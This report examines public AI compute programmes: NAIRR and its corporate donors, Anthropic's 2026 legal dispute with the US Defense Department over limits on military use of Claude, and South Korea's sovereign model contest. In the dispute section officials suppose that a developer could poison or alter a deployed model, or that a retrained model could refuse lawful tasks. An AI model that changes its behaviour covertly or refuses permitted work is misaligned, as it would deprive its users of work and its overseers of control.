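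The leading firms also benefit from public research. They can use a published technique on far more chips than anyone else, and they can hire the students NAIRR helped train. If a new method makes training 20% cheaper, a company spending $1 billion saves $200 million, while a university team spending $100,000 saves $20,000. Open research helps small developers most when it removes the need for scale, for example by letting them get good results from a small model.

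There is little evidence so far that NAIRR has changed competition between AI companies. As with INCITE, comparing small businesses whose applications succeeded with similar ones whose applications failed could provide some. Any effect on OpenAI or Google would be difficult to detect because NAIRR has so little computing power.

The stronger argument for NAIRR is that it gives the public a source of knowledge about AI that does not depend on the companies selling it. A few hundred independent researchers can find flaws that a company missed or preferred not to publish. Their findings could affect which firms customers and regulators trust, even if the same firms still have the best models.

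### Companies as suppliers of a public resource

Critics object that NAIRR cannot provide much independence if the leading firms supply it. In 2021, while the task force was still meeting, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups that study technology's effects on society, argued that building a national resource on the large technology companies' infrastructure would entrench those companies' power.

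NSF's list of contributions gives this objection some support. Seven partners stated a dollar value for what they offered, and the total is about $57 million. Nvidia and Microsoft account for $50 million of that, or 87%. The total leaves out several large contributions with no stated value, including Voltage Park's, and some of the amounts are upper limits. But $57 million is roughly what the pilot would receive in two years at the levels the congressional committees proposed.

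Besides lock-in, donations can influence which questions researchers study. Anthropic offered access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change, which would not help someone who wanted to audit Claude. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society, and up to $250,000 more for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. OpenAI's offer was more useful to critics of AI companies, but anyone who used the credits to audit OpenAI would be relying on the company they were auditing.

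The companies have since offered far more to the Genesis Mission:

| Company | Contribution to the NAIRR pilot | Pledge to the Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million | $1 billion over five years |
| OpenAI | up to $1.25 million | $200 million |
| Anthropic | model access for 10 researchers | $150 million |
| Microsoft | $20 million | $60 million |
| AWS | credits for at least 20 projects | up to $50 million in credits |

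OpenAI's Genesis pledge is 160 times its NAIRR contribution. OpenAI and other companies made their NAIRR offers earlier, when they were smaller, so the gap partly reflects their growth. But it also suggests that they expect to gain more from the national laboratories, which could become large customers, than from open academic research. If NAIRR and Genesis compete for donated GPUs during a shortage, universities may get fewer.

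NSF replies that neither the government nor the private sector could close the gap in access alone. It says the companies give academics current technology that public computers lack. A researcher studying the newest closed models has to use a service that the models' developer controls, whoever pays for it.

Supporters can also point to the variety of NAIRR's partners. They include AMD, Intel, Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, which all make alternatives to Nvidia's chips, and open-model groups such as EleutherAI and Hugging Face. A team that distrusts a company's credits can apply for time on a public supercomputer. That option protects researchers only while the public machines have free capacity, and many of those machines also use Nvidia GPUs.

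NSF's review process also offers some protection. *After the Award* (2026) compares academic access programmes, including six that OpenAI and Anthropic run. In programmes like these, the company can choose which researchers to help. With NAIRR, a public agency organises the review, so a company has less opportunity to turn down a critic quietly, though it can still decide what to offer and set the terms of use.

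The objection therefore applies more to how NAIRR is funded than to its basic design. If Congress funded more public GPUs and paid for model access at market prices, NSF could accept donations without relying on them. Better disclosure would also help. The CREATE AI Act would only require NSF to publish the categories of resources and suppliers, so the public might not learn how much of NAIRR came from Nvidia or Microsoft.

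## Anthropic's dispute with the US government over terms of use

In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. Eight months later Anthropic was among the largest donors to the Genesis Mission. The dispute is a rare test of whether a government can shape a frontier developer's conduct by granting or withdrawing access to government laboratories.

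### How frontier developers entered the laboratories

OpenAI began working with Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2024 to study how scientists could use AI safely in biology laboratories. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists at all three nuclear weapons laboratories.

Anthropic's largest early project was at Lawrence Livermore. FedScoop reported that in July 2025, after a pilot and an event that introduced thousands of the laboratory's scientists to the technology, the company offered Claude to the entire staff, as many as 10,000 people. Lawrence Berkeley also had access by early 2026, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

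Anthropic also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. Together they built a classifier, a program that separates questions about ordinary nuclear science from requests that could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic could not easily have built a reliable filter without NNSA's specialists, because they know which details are dangerous and much of that knowledge is secret. NNSA needed a developer to put the filter into a commercial chatbot.

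The laboratories got advanced models without training their own. Anthropic got demanding users and a well-known customer, and it presented Livermore as an example other DOE laboratories could learn from. In December 2025 it signed a Genesis memorandum with DOE, as OpenAI did. Anthropic described a multi-year partnership covering energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity that could affect work at all 17 laboratories.

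### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic's military work had grown at the same time. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

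Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its ordinary customers. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. It was also concerned that surveillance using AI could affect Americans' privacy in ways existing law had not anticipated.

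On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, a term for a supplier whose products could expose the government to sabotage or spying. Hegseth said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions on use. The threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

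Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

### The ban and the designation

Trump announced his order on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed. He told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

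Read literally, Hegseth's post would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Anthropic replied that he had no legal authority to order such a boycott. The formal letter, dated 3 March, was much narrower, and Amodei (2026) wrote that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. The department's chief information officer then issued a memorandum ordering department offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The California court dates the memorandum to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives 6 March.

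The department relied on two laws, which courts review separately. Anthropic filed a case against each designation on 9 March.

| | Law first passed in 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a national security system | "Any person" manipulating a product so that it fails to function |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit) |
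| First ruling | 26 March: designation suspended | 8 April: suspension refused |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Position in late November | Set aside | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

The California case also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's boycott, and the judge suspended both on 26 March. The full set of measures was in force for about four weeks.

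### What DOE and its laboratories did

DOE followed the president's order. An NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor, a trade publication on nuclear weapons and waste, that the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. NNSA sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its teams to pause any NNSA-funded work that used Claude.

The US government, not Anthropic, caused the pause. The pause probably affected Livermore most, because NNSA oversees that laboratory and pays for most of its work. It is unclear how many scientists lost access to Claude, or for how long. A team that had spent months fitting its software to Claude would have had to wait or rebuild it around another model.

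The March injunction restored the conditions that existed before 27 February. It did not require any agency to use Claude, and officials could still stop using it through lawful procedures. In August the court found that DOE and eight other agencies had acted unlawfully by ending their use of Claude on the president's order. DOE seems to have accepted Claude again by then, since its guidance for the Genesis teams chosen in July lists Claude Code as one of three example coding assistants.

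### Why the two courts disagreed

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The department's entire written justification was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the result. Michael wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

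The government had also dropped its most serious technical claim, Michael's statement that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change it during a military operation. The evidence showed that a deployed model does not change by itself and that Anthropic cannot access it once it is on military systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, but Lin noted that the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March to say they were "very close" to a deal, two days after his memorandum called the company an unacceptable threat.

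The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the designation under the 2018 law, and its majority held that this law requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using an old version forever. The majority therefore thought officials could reasonably fear that a later Claude would refuse tasks the military considered lawful and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

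The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older, narrower law, so both rulings on the designations could be correct despite their different outcomes. But the two courts disagree about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the department was retaliating against speech, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term. They may differ partly because Lin was also judging the president's and Hegseth's posts, which attacked the company's ideology at length.

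Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" appears in the 2018 law beside words such as "sabotage", so it should cover only deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its contract.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November.

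### How Anthropic could be both excluded and a donor

On 8 October, Wilkinson reported Anthropic's pledge to the Genesis Mission Consortium. The pledge came two weeks after the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's exclusion from military supply chains and five days before Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

The two facts are compatible because the surviving designation applies to the Defense Department and its contractors, not to DOE, which is a separate department. The order that had applied to DOE was no longer in force. Both supply chain laws also regulate federal purchases, and a pledge to the Consortium is a donation. However, DOE laboratories do some work for the military and might have to keep Claude out of those projects.

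Both sides also had practical reasons to cooperate. Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, hardly affect Genesis research, where scientists design things like enzymes and reactor parts. DOE wanted the best models, and Anthropic wanted to keep its place in the laboratories alongside OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's $150 million pledge was three-quarters of the most it could have earned from its two-year military agreement.

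The White House had begun to soften well before October. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, before announcing it on 7 April. Ten days later Amodei had what Anthropic called productive talks with senior White House officials. According to news reports from about that time, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which was in court defending its claim that Anthropic was a security risk.

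### What the ban cost Anthropic

The government's own business was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. The military agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.3% of the $30 billion in annualised revenue Anthropic had reached by the end of March. But Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of the risk therefore came from private companies that might drop Claude to protect their own government contracts.

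Over 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, which was paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no military role.

Anthropic's overall annualised revenue nevertheless more than tripled in the quarter when the ban began, and GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO* reports that investors later valued the company at $965 billion. These figures do not show that the ban was harmless, because most of that quarter came before the ban and the company might have grown even faster without it. When the government pointed to the rising valuation in court, Lin answered that the injunction had prevented much of the damage.

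In its share prospectus, made public on 26 October, Anthropic warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases or decide against them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of actual losses. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic was also arguing with the administration over an export control, so the Pentagon was not the only cause of its political trouble.

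Competitors gained military work quickly. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department within hours of the ban. By mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and said it would no longer rely on one provider. It did not disclose how much of this work each competitor received.

Even if one rival had taken over the entire $200 million agreement, the money would have been too small to change the ranking of the leading developers. Working inside the department may be worth more than the payments, because a company that spends three years building its models into classified systems gains clearances, trained users and experience that Anthropic would struggle to match if the department readmitted it in 2029.

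### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's main argument is that a supplier that adds its own limits lets people whom nobody elected overrule democratic decisions. Congress and the courts decide what surveillance and which weapons are lawful, and voters can remove the officials who use them. The problem grows as the government comes to depend on a supplier, because a department that has built its planning around one model cannot replace it in the middle of a war.

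Officials pointed to two incidents. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

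At the May hearing, two of the three appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the department's distrust of its supplier could justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a sensible reason for not buying a model, since the military should not have to use one it does not trust.

Hardly anyone in the case disputed that the department could switch away from Anthropic. The company had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier, and Lin wrote that the department was free to choose one. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement but instead used a rarely invoked security law. The disagreement is over whether the government may treat a company that openly refuses a contract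 term as a security threat, and so affect its dealings with other firms.

Anthropic's supporters argue that this punishes companies for setting safety limits. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic said in its request for rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That may be an overstatement, since the majority relied on evidence about Anthropic in particular. But every AI developer retrains its models and could in principle make the next version refuse a task, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any of them.

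Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared treatment similar to Anthropic's, without any findings or process. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, and former heads of the military services.

The case for company limits also has a weakness, because the public did not choose Anthropic's two restrictions and could not stop the company from changing them. Many people who approve of a ban on mass surveillance would object if another developer refused to let the government use its model to enforce tax law. Congress could settle the matter by legislating on the two uses Anthropic restricts, which would bind the military and every supplier.

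### Whether the pressure changed anyone's conduct

Anthropic adjusted its terms to work with the government. It gave the military looser rules than it gave other customers, and during the negotiations it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. The prospect of access may have contributed to these changes, although the company may have just thought the additional uses were safe enough.

Withdrawing access did not achieve the government's main aim, as Anthropic kept both limits through the threat, the ban and the September defeat, despite the risk of losing billions of dollars. It could afford this risk because private customers supplied nearly all its revenue. The government also weakened its threat by continuing to want the product. Hegseth had told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and officials were discussing Mythos within weeks of the ban.

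A smaller developer would find it much harder to refuse. If a company earned $40 million a year, half of it from federal contracts, four weeks of a boycott like Hegseth's could drive away its investors before a court ruled. It would probably accept the government's terms, and might never propose limits.

The effect on other frontier developers is less clear. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI did agree to some form of "safety layer" with the Pentagon, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Without the full contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's limits are weaker than Anthropic's or whether the ban influenced them.

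## South Korea's contest for government computing power

South Korea's government openly chooses which of its companies should lead in AI. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT selected five teams to build large AI models with government support, and planned to cut them to two through regular evaluations. The ministry wanted to concentrate scarce GPUs on the few companies with the best chance of catching up with American and Chinese developers, whereas DOE spread its first Genesis awards over almost 300 projects.

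### Five teams and what they received

The project began in June 2025 to produce a Korean model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading models (Nam, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, 2026). The ministry wanted to make the country less dependent on foreign models in technology, culture, the economy and security, according to MLex's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage advance* (2026).

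Fifteen teams applied. Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research* reports that the ministry cut them to ten after reviewing written applications and to five after presentations. The five were Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest search company; the mobile operator SK Telecom; LG AI Research, the LG group's laboratory; NC AI, which belongs to a games company; and the start-up Upstage. Together they were to receive support worth 200 billion won, or about $150 million, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025).

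Teams could apply for GPUs, data and help with staff costs. All five asked for data, and only Upstage asked for staff support, asiae.co.kr reports. GPUs were probably the largest item, since the April 2025 government plan *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (관계부처 합동, 2025) set aside 157.6 billion won to lease 2,000 of them for the project's forerunner. At first the ministry lent GPUs to only three teams. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud had their own and rented out computing power for the contest while also competing in it.

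In return, each team had to release at least half of the data it obtained with government money. Four of the five teams released everything that passed a quality check, while LG released a selection that met the minimum, according to The Financial News. Anyone in South Korea can use the data.

When the contest began, asiae.co.kr's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reported that the ministry planned to remove one team every six months. The ministry followed this plan for less than six months.

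### The first evaluation and the independence rule

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. Benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) counted for 40 of the 100 points, scores from a panel of ten outside experts for 35, and scores from 49 professional AI users, including start-up executives, for 25. LG won with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

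These scores made the models look closer to the world's best than they were. Ten of the benchmark points depended on how a team did against a foreign model it had named as its target, and both LG and Upstage got all ten. The ministry acknowledged at its briefing that the models still trailed the most advanced ones.

The ministry eliminated NC AI, which had the lowest total score, and Naver Cloud, which scored among the top four but broke a rule. The rule, quoted in Digital Today, required each team to carry out "everything from model design to pre-training" itself rather than adapt a foreign model. Teams could use open-source designs and code, but they had to reset the weights and train them from scratch.

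Naver's model could process video and sound as well as text, using encoders that turn images or sound into numbers a language model can work with. Naver had taken the encoders' weights from an open model and left them unchanged. According to the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Naver later explained that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the system, but the evaluation was already over.

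The ministry gave two reasons for the independence rule, and only the second counts strongly against Naver. The first was that Korea should control its models in any situation, free of foreign interference. A foreign supplier could hardly have taken the encoders away, because they had no restrictive licence and Naver had its own copy. The second reason was that teams should do the training themselves "rather than free-riding on someone else's training experience", and a team that copies finished weights doesn't learn how to produce them.

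Naver could fairly argue that using an external encoder is common practice, as the ministry itself said, and that retraining one takes GPUs the team could use for the language model. The ministry had not made clear beforehand how much borrowing it would allow. It later promised to score teams according to how much of the training they did themselves. Critics had also accused other teams of copying. The experts found that Upstage and SK Telecom had credited some references poorly but had designed and trained their models themselves.

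With only three teams left, the ministry opened a fourth place to any capable company, including the two it had just removed. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao, a large internet company, said they were not interested. Many in the industry thought a second defeat would hurt a company more than the support would help it, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). The place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up that had not won a place in 2025. The ministry promised it the same GPUs and amount of time as the other teams.

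### How the highest-scoring model lost

In August 2026 the ministry removed Motif, whose model Motif 3 had scored highest among the four teams on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international measure that combines many tests. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world, higher than any other model from outside the United States and China.

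The ministry at first published only averages and gaps. It named the top scorer in each category on 20 August and released full scores a week later, after Motif complained and the other teams agreed. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives these results, with the maximum for each category in brackets:

| Team | International index (25) | Government agency's tests (15) | Experts (35) | Start-up executives (15) | Public (10) | Total (100) |
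|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

The two user panels together decided the result, although Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said no single category had. If the panels' 25 points had not counted, Motif would have come second, 0.1 points behind Upstage, and LG would have been eliminated.

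How the ministry converted the index into points mattered just as much. Motif scored 47.4 on the index and LG scored 31.0. The ministry treated 100 as full marks, which no model was near, so Motif's lead of 16.4 shrank to about four points. If the ministry had given the best team all 25 points and scaled the others to match, Motif would have finished with 78.9 points and LG with 77.6, and LG, rather than Motif, would have finished last and lost its GPUs. The ministry had agreed its method with all four teams beforehand, so Motif could have objected earlier, though few people would notice a technical choice about scaling in advance.

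Motif also asked whether the users knew who had made each model, because people may trust LG or SK Telecom more than a start-up they have never heard of. It is unclear whether the users knew. The scores for Upstage, another start-up, suggest that fame was not the only factor, although Upstage is better known than Motif. The users tried websites built on the models, so a poor website could also have lowered a good model's score.

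The ministry defended the weights by saying that the project was meant to produce models people would use (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Some competitors had suggested that Motif had tuned its model to the index, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*).

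### How good the surviving models are

The three remaining teams have each produced at least two generations of models. SK Telecom's first, A.X K1, had 519 billion parameters and used 33 billion of them for each token. SK Telecom (2025) called it the first Korean model of that size. The company entered A.X K2 in the second evaluation, and Upstage entered Solar Open2. LG expanded its K-EXAONE model to 750 billion parameters, while leading foreign models were growing to between one and three trillion, according to *Top AAII Motif Eliminated* (Kim, 2026).

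None of the three was near the 95% target on the international index. Nine models ranked above Motif's, so the leader scored at least 47.4. Upstage therefore had at most 79% of the leading score, SK Telecom 74% and LG 65%. The real percentages are probably lower. An index score doesn't directly measure usefulness, and the Korean models did better on the government agency's tests, which include Korean language and safety. Ryu said the gap with the world's best had narrowed since January.

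Customers seem less convinced. In September, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon wrote that many Korean workplaces still used Chinese open-weight models and that the next goal should be a model people choose (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*).

### What happened to the companies that lost

Companies that lost the contest could still do business with the government. Naver, for example, was removed from the contest but remains one of the government's main computing suppliers. The ministry is spending 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 GPUs and placing them with Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, according to the OECD's entry on the *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). Naver also works with the French developer Mistral AI to sell AI to Korean factories.

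Kakao and KT, which also missed selection in 2025, won two of the three places in August 2026 in a programme to give the whole population a free chatbot and AI agents. SK Telecom won the other. The programme has 250 billion won for 2027, more than the original support for all five contest teams, as 서 (2026) reports in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*. The chatbot has to use Korean models, so it could also give their developers customers.

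Ryu praised Motif's technology but said the ministry would offer the company no help beyond the programmes open to everyone. Motif had told the ministry that it wanted an explanation rather than reinstatement.

### Whether the support changed who leads

The teams' large models came after August 2025, but this is only weak evidence that the GPUs were responsible, because the ministry had picked companies that were already good at building AI models. LG, for example, had presented EXAONE 4.0 two weeks before the selection.

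The support was worth far more to some teams than to others. In the second half of 2026, each remaining team got about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs, up from about 768 in the first half. Renting 1,000 of them for six months costs roughly 40 billion won, or $30 million. That could pay for most of a start-up's training, but SK Telecom already had a large GPU cluster, and Anthropic was spending that much every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. Government GPUs could plausibly change the ranking of Korea's AI companies, but not their position relative to the American leaders.

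Comparing the teams weakens the case further. Motif had government GPUs for about half as long as LG and Upstage did, yet it scored higher than both on the international index. Longer access evidently did not guarantee a better model, but one company is very little evidence, and the others may have spent more effort on usability.

A better comparison will be possible in 2027. Motif finished only 3.2 points behind LG, so the two were close when Motif lost its GPUs and LG got more. If LG pulls ahead over the next year, the government's support may have been the reason. But LG also has a rich parent company, and the ministry's decision may itself have hurt Motif. An industry official told Nam that people could see the eliminated companies as technologically weak. If customers and investors took that view, their reaction would make the government's choice look right even if it was wrong.

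### The case for concentrating GPUs

Companies and experts told the ministry that Korea could not catch up if it kept dividing its GPUs among teams, Ryu said in 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. Training a very large model takes thousands of chips working together, and three teams with 1,000 each cannot simply combine their results.

The arithmetic partly supports this. The table uses the same assumptions as for Solstice and counts each of the planned Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs as two B200s.

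| GPUs | Period | Share of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 B200s (one team) | six months | 3% |
| 3,000 B200s (all three teams) | six months | 9% |
| 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs | one year | 125% |

Giving everything to one team would have tripled its computing power but still left it far behind. Most of the improvement in the last row comes from buying many more and newer chips, which the government plans to do in a separate frontier programme. According to 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*, the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget on 2 December 2026 with 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and staff to start work on a world-class model. That is 23 times the original support for the five teams. Even so, Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, and he hopes to come close to the best Chinese models.

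Concentration also makes the choice of company matter more. Bae told the National Assembly in October that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier programme to the contest's two finalists. 서 (2026) reports in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* that the ministry decided to hold a new competition instead, because giving 10,000 or more GPUs to companies that had been getting 1,000 would look like favouritism. The government will also buy a stake instead of giving a grant, so taxpayers could share in the profits, but the government would have a financial interest in its chosen company beating the others. The plan counts on another 11 trillion won from private investors. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, warned that the resulting company could have a monopoly.

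The ministry expects to choose the recipient around February 2027, when it will also pick the two finalists of the original contest. It says the finalists will keep getting GPUs, but it has not decided whether to support them in the same way as before. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that both programmes are needed. He said that if the frontier programme succeeds, companies and public bodies will probably use its model instead of the finalists' models.

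### What the evaluations reward

Companies that depend on government GPUs have to build what the evaluators score. Several academics made this criticism in 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University argued that if an international index counts for more than 20% to 30% of the score, Korea ends up spending its national budget on doing well on a foreign leaderboard. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University wanted the evaluation to give more weight to the needs of Korean industry, language and security.

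Giving more weight to practical use can favour companies that already have customers. The ministry praised SK Telecom for its large commercial deployments and Upstage for its work with the web portal Daum. Motif, which the ministry described as a small research-focused company, had less practical use to show. Lee Seung-hyun suggested replacing users' impressions with figures that others can reproduce, such as response time, running cost and results in real workplaces.

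The ministry can reply that it has to judge the teams because it is spending public money and has too few GPUs for everyone. The deadlines may also have pushed the teams to work faster. All four models in the second round made Epoch AI's list of notable models. But Bae himself has become less sure of the design. In August he questioned whether a system planned a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI changes every few months. In September he wrote that GPUs had been scarce when the ministry planned the contest, and that the ministry should now think less about whom to eliminate and more about how to help more companies grow.

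The entry rule probably narrowed the range of approaches more than the scoring did. It required every team to train a large general model from scratch, the most expensive way to get one. A company that adapted a strong foreign open model for Korean shipyards or hospitals could not take part, even if its product was more useful to those customers than anything the five teams made.
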